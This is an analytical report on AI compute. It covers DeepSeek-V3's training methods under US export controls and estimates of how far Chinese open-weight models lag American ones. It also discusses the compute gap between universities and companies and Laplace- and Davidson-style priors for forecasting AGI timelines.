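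The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products in an 8-bit matrix multiplication. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. The engineers had the chip move each partial sum to its ordinary cores after every 128 products and add the partial sums there in a 32-bit format. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the network, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

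A second group of measures dealt with communication between machines. For each token, V3 chooses eight of 256 subnetworks, called experts, which are spread across different machines. Sending the tokens back and forth took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that feeds text into the network from both ends, so a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. This requires 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle communication instead of the model's calculations.

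The engineers also limited each token to at most four machines, although its eight experts could otherwise be spread across eight. Connections between machines carry 50 gigabytes per second and those inside a machine carry 160, so the program sends a token once to each of those machines, then passes it to the right chips over the faster links.

Only some of these measures were responses to the export controls. The connections between machines, for example, are the same ones that clusters of H100s commonly use. The H800's disadvantage is its slower links inside a machine. DeepSeek's most direct response was to avoid splitting single matrix multiplications among several chips, which would have sent a lot of traffic over those links. The engineers therefore had to fit more of the work into each chip's memory, partly by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

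The 8-bit method is weaker evidence that scarcity leads to new ideas. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that scaling numbers in small groups closely resembles a format from 2023, and that Nvidia had already announced support for such formats in Blackwell, its next generation of chips. Engineers with all the chips they wanted had reached a similar solution. DeepSeek's contribution was to show that 8-bit training works in a very large model.

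### The gap between Chinese and American models

The most capable Chinese models are open-weight, while the most capable American ones are closed, so researchers usually estimate the gap between the two countries by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes one for cybersecurity. The British and American governments' testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, have both evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026.

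| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | Best at each time | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, long tasks | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
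| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about which dates to use when measuring the lag. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were published on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. But customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's service since October 23 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and measured at that date, the lag was 52 days.

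The choice of tasks matters more. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only a seven-month-old one when it had to work through a long attack on a simulated network. Public tests also make open models look better. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or train it on web pages that happen to contain the answers. The gap isn't always larger in cybersecurity, since CAISI found a smaller one there.

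All these figures leave out models that American labs have not released. Nathan Lambert also argues, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. So the lag in practical usefulness is probably longer than three months.

Even a seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the leader would train with about 1.5 times as much compute as a developer three months behind, and about 2.6 times as much as one seven months behind. But by Epoch AI's count, about seven times as much AI compute has gone to the United States as to China since 2022. Lambert also finds it surprising that the leading closed models have not pulled further ahead.

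### Efficiency or following

One explanation is that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. V3 fits this explanation, since its engineers worked hard on measures that a company with ten times as many chips could have skipped. Barnett also found that many innovations take only a few chips to develop, so developers could still look for better methods under the controls.

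Another explanation is that a follower needs fewer resources than a leader, because it knows which approaches work and can skip many failed experiments. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI did not publish its training method, so DeepSeek had to find its own, but DeepSeek knew that such a model was possible.

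A follower can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek's V3 acquired some of the reasoning of R1, another DeepSeek model, in a post-training stage of only 5,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models as well, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much that would have contributed.

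Amazon's experience suggests that following the leaders isn't a sufficient explanation. Its model Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1, 2026 and was 175 days behind the leaders. Amazon can follow them as easily as Moonshot can and owns far more chips, yet its model trails Moonshot's by about three months. Some Chinese teams therefore seem unusually skilled. The comparison doesn't show that scarcity made them so, and Amazon may have given the project only a small part of its compute.

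Chinese developers describe the shortage of computing power as a handicap. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, as quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in saying so, since he wanted the chips. Moonshot provides stronger evidence. It unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot was turning away paying customers, so clever training methods had not fixed its shortage.

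Krywko suggests that this shortage makes it sensible to give the weights away, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Moonshot loses some subscription income but gains users it could not have served. But these users' conversations go to other companies. Lambert expects closed labs to pull ahead by training their models on feedback from users, so a lab with too little compute to serve customers today could have worse models later.

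### How scarce the chips really were

Both explanations assume that Chinese developers had few chips, and this assumption is the weakest part of the experiment. Until October 2023, DeepSeek could legally buy H800s, the chips it used to train V3. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the first controls. Such stockpiles help explain V3 but not the models of 2026. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 A100s are as fast as about 3,200 H100s, while OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

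Licensed sales in one quarter of 2026 came to $2.4 billion. Assuming a price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 60,000 chips, or 29 times as many as in the cluster that trained V3.

Smuggling may have been on a similar scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the same assumed price, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 80,000 chips. This is an indirect estimate, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains AI chips. But smuggling through Malaysia does happen. In October 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* reported a seizure of servers falsely declared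 as electrical components. The shipment was worth about 0.4% of the discrepancy.

More direct evidence comes from the models. Training starts from random weights, and traces of these starting values survive in the finished model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue searched for the hardware that would reproduce the starting values. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The same companies' earlier models match Hopper chips. DePue confirmed the result on real Blackwell chips for two of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The traces show what kind of chip created the starting weights, and the companies probably used the same kind for training. The traces don't show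 whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

Renting computing power abroad was the easiest way around the controls, because until November 2026 the controls mainly governed where chips went, not who used them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

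박지은 (Park Ji-eun, 2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, across one data centre or several linked ones. Regulators calculate this measure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

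12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At DeepSeek's reported efficiency, 760 chips could train V3 in about five months, but they would be far too few to train a leading model of 2026.

Chinese chips are the remaining source of computing power. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how to run DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek had been serving on Nvidia H800s, on a Huawei machine. Even if Huawei's chips are less suitable for training, each one used to answer users' questions can free an Nvidia chip for research. The controls could therefore affect research less as Chinese factories produce more chips, even without any gain in efficiency.

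### Evidence that would decide

The most useful missing fact is how much compute each Chinese developer used, including rented and smuggled chips. Researchers could then check whether Chinese models needed fewer training operations than American models with the same score. American open-weight models would make the fairest comparison, because their developers publish the number of weights and often the number of training tokens. Those two numbers are enough to estimate the training operations, as for V3 and Llama. If the Chinese models needed just as many operations, the shortage was smaller than people thought.

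An experiment would make the role of distillation easier to measure. A developer could train two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's answers in its training data and one without, and see how much extra compute the second needed to match the first. American labs could also publish how many answers they think Chinese developers collected.

The November 2026 rule offers a better test than the earlier controls, provided the government enforces it. If rented Blackwell chips were important, their loss should affect Chinese models from about the middle of 2027. The effect would be best measured by comparing Moonshot and DeepSeek with Amazon and other American developers of open-weight models, who follow the same leaders but can buy any chip they like. The lag behind the best closed models would be misleading, because it would also grow if American labs sped up. The best Chinese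 open model is now about three months ahead of the best American one. If that lead disappears within a year of the rule taking effect, while Chinese developers are training with less compute, the shortage will have hurt them more than the lessons they learned from it helped.

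## Universities and companies: who can do the research, and on what

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and is still considered short of computing power. A typical university researcher has about four. Four chips are enough for some of the field's most useful work but far too few for the rest, so how much the gap limits researchers depends on what they study.

### Models, papers and people

University laboratories used to build most of the largest AI systems. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most training compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only company researchers built 81% of them. The largest language-type model from a university-led team, a protein model, used less than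 1% of the compute of the largest company model, even though the team could use supercomputers at Oak Ridge.

Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that companies made nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and that Epoch AI's records list none from universities. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 models from companies, five from companies and universities together, one from a university and two from other organisations. These counts favour companies because a model can qualify as notable by being widely used, and companies have more customers. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only that way and still found the same shift towards companies.

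Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68% of the total in 2024 compared with 11% for companies, according to Stanford HAI. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while companies' share of notable models kept growing. One explanation is that companies now publish less of their best work.

Companies also hire most of the new researchers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went straight to industry and that companies had built the ten largest models, as summarized in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). The share going to industry was slightly lower in 2024, when about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies and 32% to universities, according to Stanford HAI. The number of new PhDs grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024,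 and Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth to academia. It also describes industry's share as flat, but that share would have fallen if academia had taken all the growth.

### What researchers have to work with

The most-quoted figures on access to computing power come from Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. Of the NLP researchers who reported how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Of all 312 respondents, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing power. Lee and colleagues ran the survey in July 2021, so it describes the field before ChatGPT.

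Newer surveys found similar numbers of chips. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, questioned 50 academics in April 2024 and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about large general-purpose models. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46.

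The difference between median and mean also explains why studies disagree about how far companies are ahead. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 used hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between universities and companies in the same year. In their survey, 15 of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had held 86% of the total, and the differences were largest among researchers at big companies. So a typical company researcher in 2021 may have had little more computing power than an academic, while a few had thousands of chips.

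In a 2022 survey of more than 500 American AI researchers, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (*Resource Democratization*, 2024) also found no meaningful difference between university and company researchers in the number of GPU-hours they reported using for their most demanding project. But GPU-hours don't account for the chip used, so an hour on a $1,300 gaming card counts the same as an hour on a $19,000 data-centre chip more than four times as fast. The company researchers did report spending significantly more money.

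Chips have improved, so four GPUs do much more than they used to. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the hardware reported in 13,921 papers from three language conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median peak speed of the reported hardware rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, slightly more than that of one H100. By comparison, the training compute of leading language models grew fivefold a year, which amounts to about 3,000-fold over five years.

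Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long various machines would take to train Pythia, a family of openly published language models.

| Weights in the model | Four RTX 3090 gaming cards | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

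These times assume careful tuning. With default settings, four A100s would take 41 days instead of 18 to train the billion-weight model, so a laboratory without a good engineer loses more than half of its hardware's potential speed. Few academics can rent more chips, since 85% of those surveyed had no budget for cloud computing. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

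### Whether compute is what researchers lack

Gelles and colleagues dispute the assumption that computing power is the main obstacle. In their survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised skill as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and only about a fifth would buy computing power. Respondents also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. The exceptions were respondents who already used a lot of compute and wanted more.

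These answers are good evidence about the projects people had chosen, but weaker evidence about those they never considered. Researchers who wanted to train very large models in 2022 had probably joined a company or changed subject. Hanson suspected the same kind of selection in early AI. The field has also changed since the survey. By Hao and colleagues' count, papers about large general-purpose models rose from 2% of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

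More computing power seems to help papers modestly, judging by their citations. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by reported computing power. Each year, the top fifth accounted for 84% to 90% of the computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of the papers in the top fifth were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher.

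Even that small effect may not come from the hardware, because well-equipped groups also tend to have famous members and good engineers. On the other hand, nobody in the sample could afford 10,000 GPUs, so the comparison can't show what universities would achieve with that many. It shows only that a paper with 32 GPUs does little better than one with four.

### Public machines

Several governments have responded by offering researchers shared computers. The largest American effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), whose pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost 200 times as much, but the award pays for organising the resource rather than for a large stock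 of chips, so its size doesn't indicate NAIRR's computing power.

Gelles and colleagues cite earlier proposals for NAIRR that came to $2.25 billion. At $40,000 per chip, that would buy about 56,000 chips if none of it went to electricity or staff. Switzerland has planned 10,000 H100s for all its universities.

| | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Typical academic project | 4 |
| Eight H100s for each of 900 NAIRR teams (hypothetical) | 7,200 |
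| Swiss universities' planned shared supply | 10,000 |
| NAIRR, if the proposed $2.25 billion all went on chips | 56,000 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |

No public programme on this scale would let universities compete with frontier labs, but many useful experiments need far less computing power. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 innovations he studied. Giving every NAIRR team eight H100s would take less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Renting them for a year at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour would cost $95 million to $190 million, an amount the five hyperscalers together spend on capital investment in less than three hours.

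Public machines can also reproduce inequality between universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on national systems from 2014 to 2023. These universities also had 71% of the users, so their users got only about 20% more time on average than users elsewhere. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from who applies, and allocating time more evenly among applicants would hardly change it. Smaller universities need staff who can write proposals and help people run programs on a large machine. The figures cover all sciences, and AI research may be more or less concentrated.

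Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidised computing could widen the gaps between institutions if only those with enough data and skilled people can use it. The gap in research spending between American computing departments is already growing. Over the latest year in Allen and Taufer's figures, spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile and stayed nearly flat in the bottom quarter.

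### Effects on research topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether companies were making the field less varied. They used software to sort AI preprints posted up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. They measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two.

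By measures of how evenly papers are spread, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Some checks with other methods showed a decline at the end. This is evidence that diversity had stopped growing after a long rise, but only weak evidence that it had begun to fall.

Companies and universities differ more clearly in how varied their research is. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group, and papers with company authors were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning, and did less on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. But when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published, only five of their 18 estimates of the company effect were statistically significant at the 5% level. MIT, Stanford,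 Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the least varied research, along with Google and Microsoft.

Later work agrees that research has concentrated on language models but disagrees on when this began. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) reports that inequality among 150 AI topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. It presents this as consistent with the earlier finding that AI research narrowed, but Klinger and colleagues found that diversity rose strongly just after 2012. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more alike in subject, while physics and mathematics papers show almost no such change.

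A topic's share of AI research can shrink even when the number of papers on it doesn't. At one language conference, papers on large language models rose from almost none in 2022 to about 445 in 2025, while several older topics stayed at about the same number, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). AI publications as a whole more than doubled between 2013 and 2024, so a topic with a constant number of papers over that period would have lost more than half its share, though as many people may still have been working on it.

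None of these studies shows that companies' computing power caused the convergence. Researchers may have moved to the method that worked best, and existing chips and software gave them another reason to do so. A field can also become uniform without companies, as the AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s showed.

Companies have also made more research possible by giving away expensive models. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. In Hao and colleagues' sample, the most-used models were Meta's open-weight Llama models. Only 13% of the papers in that sample dealt with pretraining. Most studied, adapted or applied finished models, which a student with four GPUs can do even if the model cost millions of dollars to train.

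When companies release models, more people can contribute to research, but they are steered towards the models that companies choose to release. A thousand groups adapting Llama may explore many applications but only one basic design. These releases therefore probably lead researchers to study more questions about language models but fewer alternatives to them. Few universities can test an alternative at a convincing size, since training even a model with 6.9 billion weights would take four A100 GPUs almost half a year.

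### Effects on outside scrutiny

The evidence of harm is stronger for outside scrutiny of models than for the choice of research topics. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. University teams released code for 81% of their papers. The estimated rate for teams entirely from companies was about 32 percentage points lower, though the sample is so small that the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The field has since become more closed. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and only four with open-source training code.

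Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 system for matching pictures with text, as an example of what the field loses when few people can repeat an experiment. Researchers first credited CLIP's success mainly to its training objective. Controlled experiments showing that the objective deserved less credit came three years later, and by then other groups had built on the wrong explanation.

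Researchers' independence matters as well as their equipment. Klinger and colleagues note that Google opposed a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and that two of the company's leading ethics researchers left afterwards. A tenured professor risks less by criticising a company's product than an employee does, although universities also depend on companies for grants, data and jobs.

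For much of this work, access to models matters more than access to chips, because studying a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest "structured access", in which a company lets outside researchers examine a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. Open weights give researchers more freedom but require more hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each they fill more than eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, twice what the typical academic has. A modest public supply of computing power would help with this work even if no one used it to train a large model.

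### Effects on speed, and competition inside companies

The least settled part of the dispute is whether concentration slows progress. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that "homogeneity kills research", because the dominant kind of language model may be the best only among similar designs. That is possible, but AI has improved very quickly while research has converged. When many people work on one design, they can find improvements to it sooner, but they risk missing a better design, and nobody can observe how fast the missed design would have progressed.

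Research done with modest resources still matters. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer weights, largely because its training data was carefully selected. But a model with 32 billion weights is still far too large for a university group to train on four chips, and resources that are modest by the standards of frontier labs can be out of reach for almost everybody else.

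Company researchers share their employer's chips with customers, large training runs and, increasingly, AI coding systems, whose share of OpenAI's research compute grew rapidly in 2026. A larger share for those systems leaves a smaller share for experiments, though total compute may still grow.

Companies rarely publish how they divide the remaining chips among teams, so outsiders can't tell how hard individual researchers have to compete for them. The competition should affect large experiments most. Renting eight H100s for a month costs roughly $9,000 to $17,000, which is little compared with a researcher's salary. Renting 1,000 costs $1.1 million to $2.2 million, and a manager has to weigh a test of that size against other projects or paying customers. An unusual idea can therefore fail to get a large test at a rich company as well as at a poor university.

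Still, company researchers have advantages besides their GPUs. They can use models months before the public can, according to *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay by Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) on why they stayed in academia. The essay also cites OpenAI's own estimate that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. If this is even roughly right, the labs are gaining research labour as well as computing power, and universities will need to budget for both AI agents and GPUs.

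### A study that could show what academic compute changes

Comparing well-equipped researchers with others can't settle these disputes, because talented researchers attract more equipment. A public programme could provide better evidence by allocating computing time by lottery. NAIRR, for example, already receives proposals for computing time. Reviewers could reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest for a large allocation, while those not drawn would get the usual small one. After three to five years, any systematic difference between the two groups would come from the computing power.

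The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose extra compute caused the whole difference that Chen and colleagues observed, raising a paper's chance of being in the most-cited tenth from 9.1% to 14.5%. A study would need about 560 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. With NAIRR's 900 teams split in two, each team would have to contribute at least one or two papers. If hardware caused only half of the difference, the study would need about 2,000 papers per group.

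The study should measure other outcomes besides citations. To measure effects on topics, it could record whether winners tried methods outside the mainstream or moved towards larger language models. To measure scrutiny, it could count the published results that the teams checked and corrected. To measure speed, it could track how many of their methods later appeared in leading models, as Barnett did in reverse, though frontier labs' secrecy would hide some of them. Adding a third group that received money for engineers instead of chips would test Gelles and colleagues' claim that people are the scarcer resource.

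Funders who object to leaving good proposals to chance could instead compare applicants just above and just below the existing cut-off, whose quality should be nearly the same. Researchers could also compare Swiss universities with similar ones in neighbouring countries before and after the new chips arrived. A single country's results could have other causes, but this comparison would at least test an allocation far larger than most academics have had.

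## What the history of effort implies for forecasts

Researchers have worked on AI for seventy years without building a machine that can do everything a person can. This is weaker evidence that the problem is very hard if most of those years saw little work. If the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year since 1956, about two thirds of all AI research took place in the last ten years, and less than 3% in the first 35.

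### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For a run of n failures, the same reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next trial fails too. Over m more trials these fractions multiply, most of the terms cancel, and

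chance of at least one success = 1 − (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1) = m ÷ (n + m + 1).

If each calendar year of AI research is a trial, the field has had 70 failures and will have ten more trials in the next decade. The chance of success by then is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. If each unit of effort is a trial instead, and the field does as much work in the next ten years as in the last seventy, the chance is about 50%. In general, if cumulative effort grows k-fold, the chance of success over that period is close to 1 − 1/k.

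| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A calendar year, leaving out 1960 to 1990 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| A unit of effort, if the total doubles | n | n | 50% |
| One operation, if total compute grows a thousandfold | n | 999n | 99.9% |
| A doubling of the largest training run, if it grows a thousandfold | 74 | 10 | 12% |

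On an extreme version of Moravec's view, the years from 1960 to 1990 would not count, because the computing power available to an AI program hardly changed. Leaving them out raises the chance only from 12% to 20%. Future effort matters much more, as long as it is large compared with all past effort.

The plain rule fails when compute grows a thousandfold. Between AlexNet and Grok 4, the compute used in a leading training run grew about a billionfold. If total compute grew as fast, a forecaster in 2012 who counted every operation as a trial would have put the chance of failure by now at one in a billion. But a thousand times as many operations are not a thousand times as many attempts, because most of the extra operations go into larger models, and each larger model is still one attempt.

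Counting doublings avoids this. Compute doubled roughly 74 times between about 30,000 operations in 1952 and Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, and a thousandfold increase adds ten more doublings. The chance drops from 99.9% to 12%, although the forecast of compute is the same. Laplace's rule doesn't determine which count is right, because that depends on how quickly returns to extra effort diminish.

The rule's early estimates are also far too high. It would have given AI a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years would have been 99%.

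### Davidson's report of 2021

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, tried to repair the rule. He wanted to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and compute had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should believe in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

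His main change was to let the forecaster choose the chance that the first trial succeeds. If that chance is 1/N, the rule becomes

chance of success = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. After 64 years without success, it gives a 20% probability of success in the 16 years to 2036. With N = 300, Davidson's preferred value, the probability is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%.

Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. Eleven big successes of science and engineering took a median of 75 years, although this sample excludes failures. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. If only two past technologies changed work and society as much as AGI would, the yearly chance should be below about 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and accepted yearly chances from 1/1,000 to 1/100. His central value implies a 25% chance of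 AGI in the first century of research.

The choice of N also determines how much the history of effort matters. With N = 100, a forecaster who starts counting in 2000 instead of 1956 gets 12% for 2036 instead of 9%. With N = 1,000, both starting dates give 1.5%. Decades of failure are important evidence only to someone who expected early success, so a forecaster who always thought AGI would take centuries should hardly change their estimate because of arguments about how hard people tried in the 1970s.

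Davidson then replaced years with research effort. He rejected counting each researcher-year as a trial because, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each new year contains the same share of all the work done so far. The rule would then give the same chance of success every year, even after a million years of failure.

He used a 1% increase in total researcher-years instead, and justified it with a standard economic model of research:

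rate of progress = δ × number of researchers × A^φ.

A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent φ says whether earlier progress makes new progress easier (above 0) or harder (below 0). If φ is below 1, adding up the progress over time gives

A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ)),

where R is all the researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. With φ = 0.5, that is about 2%. Davidson assumed that each such step in technology is equally likely to produce AGI.

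He counted each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run as one compute trial. He would have preferred to use the total compute spent on AI research, but that is harder to measure. To compare compute with people, he used an estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for one image recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled in that time, so he counted one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

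| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Defining trials by research or compute gives a higher chance of AGI than defining them by calendar year, because Davidson expected research and compute to grow unusually fast. He initially weighted the three kinds of trial equally, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and lowered the weight of any version that had expected AGI by 2020. His combined estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

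### Objections, and what has happened since

In his reply to the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson discusses the objection that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. On this view, AGI would be built in stages, so the chance must have been close to zero in 1957 and higher later. Davidson tested models in which several problems have to be solved, and from about 50 years into the research, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simple model's.

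The forecasts agree because they don't assume how many problems remain. Ignoring the state of the technology in this way is a serious weakness. If a forecaster knows that three independent problems are still unsolved, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance of solving all three by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the problems may not be independent. Neural networks improved speech recognition, translation and image recognition within a few years of one another, so a method that solves one of the remaining problems may help with the rest.

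Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec in 1998, reviewed Davidson's work in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), which opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with ones that scatter them through the text. Scattered assumptions are a fair worry here, because the final 8% depends on weights that Davidson set by intuition. Davidson published a calculator for readers who preferred other values, and Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) set out the assumptions in diagrams.

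Compute has grown much faster than Davidson's cautious scenario. In that scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, and computing would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. He put GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations and $4.6 million, so the run of 2036 would take

3 × 10²³ × (100 ÷ 4.6) × 100 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

In 2025, Grok 4 came close to the amount of training computation that Davidson had cautiously expected by 2036. Counted in 1% steps, about 97% of the growth he expected had happened eleven years early, without producing AGI. Training runs have also passed 10²⁴ operations, his estimate of the computation a person's brain does in the first 30 years of life. One of his hypotheses gave a 50% chance of AGI by that point.

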